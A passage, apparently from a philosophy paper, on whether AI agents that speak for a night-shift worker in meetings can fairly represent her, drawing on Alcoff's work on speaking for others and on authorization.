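| Others can use a model of her | The complaint about uses she agreed to | Copies, practice negotiations and disclosures she didn't agree to |
| People should take formal decisions themselves | Little, on Lazar and Manuali's view | Any discretion the agent has in a vote |

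Alcoff describes two times when someone authorized another person to speak for them. She asked her partner to speak for her in the delivery room, and a student asked her to speak on the student's behalf at a meeting with the university's chancellor. She thinks permission helps but does not remove the whole problem, because the speaker still interprets what the other person wants and presents a version of them to the audience. The exception is a speaker who only reads out a text that the other person wrote. Maria could use this exception for the points she cares about most by having her agent deliver her own sentences about family reports unchanged.

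Some acts may be possible only for the person herself. A worker's agent could accept two weeks' back pay for the shifts she lost if the mandate she gave it allowed this. But it is hard to see how it could forgive the agency for the reprimand. It could pass on her forgiveness, but only if she had already forgiven the agency.

Her authorization also doesn't stop the agency from quoting her agent as the voice of the whole night shift, as it might have quoted the twin. Objecting may not help because, as Townsend and Lupin point out, an audience can keep treating someone as a group's spokesperson even when neither that person nor the group accepts it.

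Choosing an agent removes the expressive objection only if Maria had a real alternative. Alcoff stresses that social conditions shape the options people have when they speak. If the meeting is always in the afternoon, Maria can only send an agent, lose sleep or stay silent, so the agency can't treat her choice as proof that she didn't want to come. To give her a real choice, the developer could hold some meetings just before the night shift and pay the workers for their time, though she might still send the agent.
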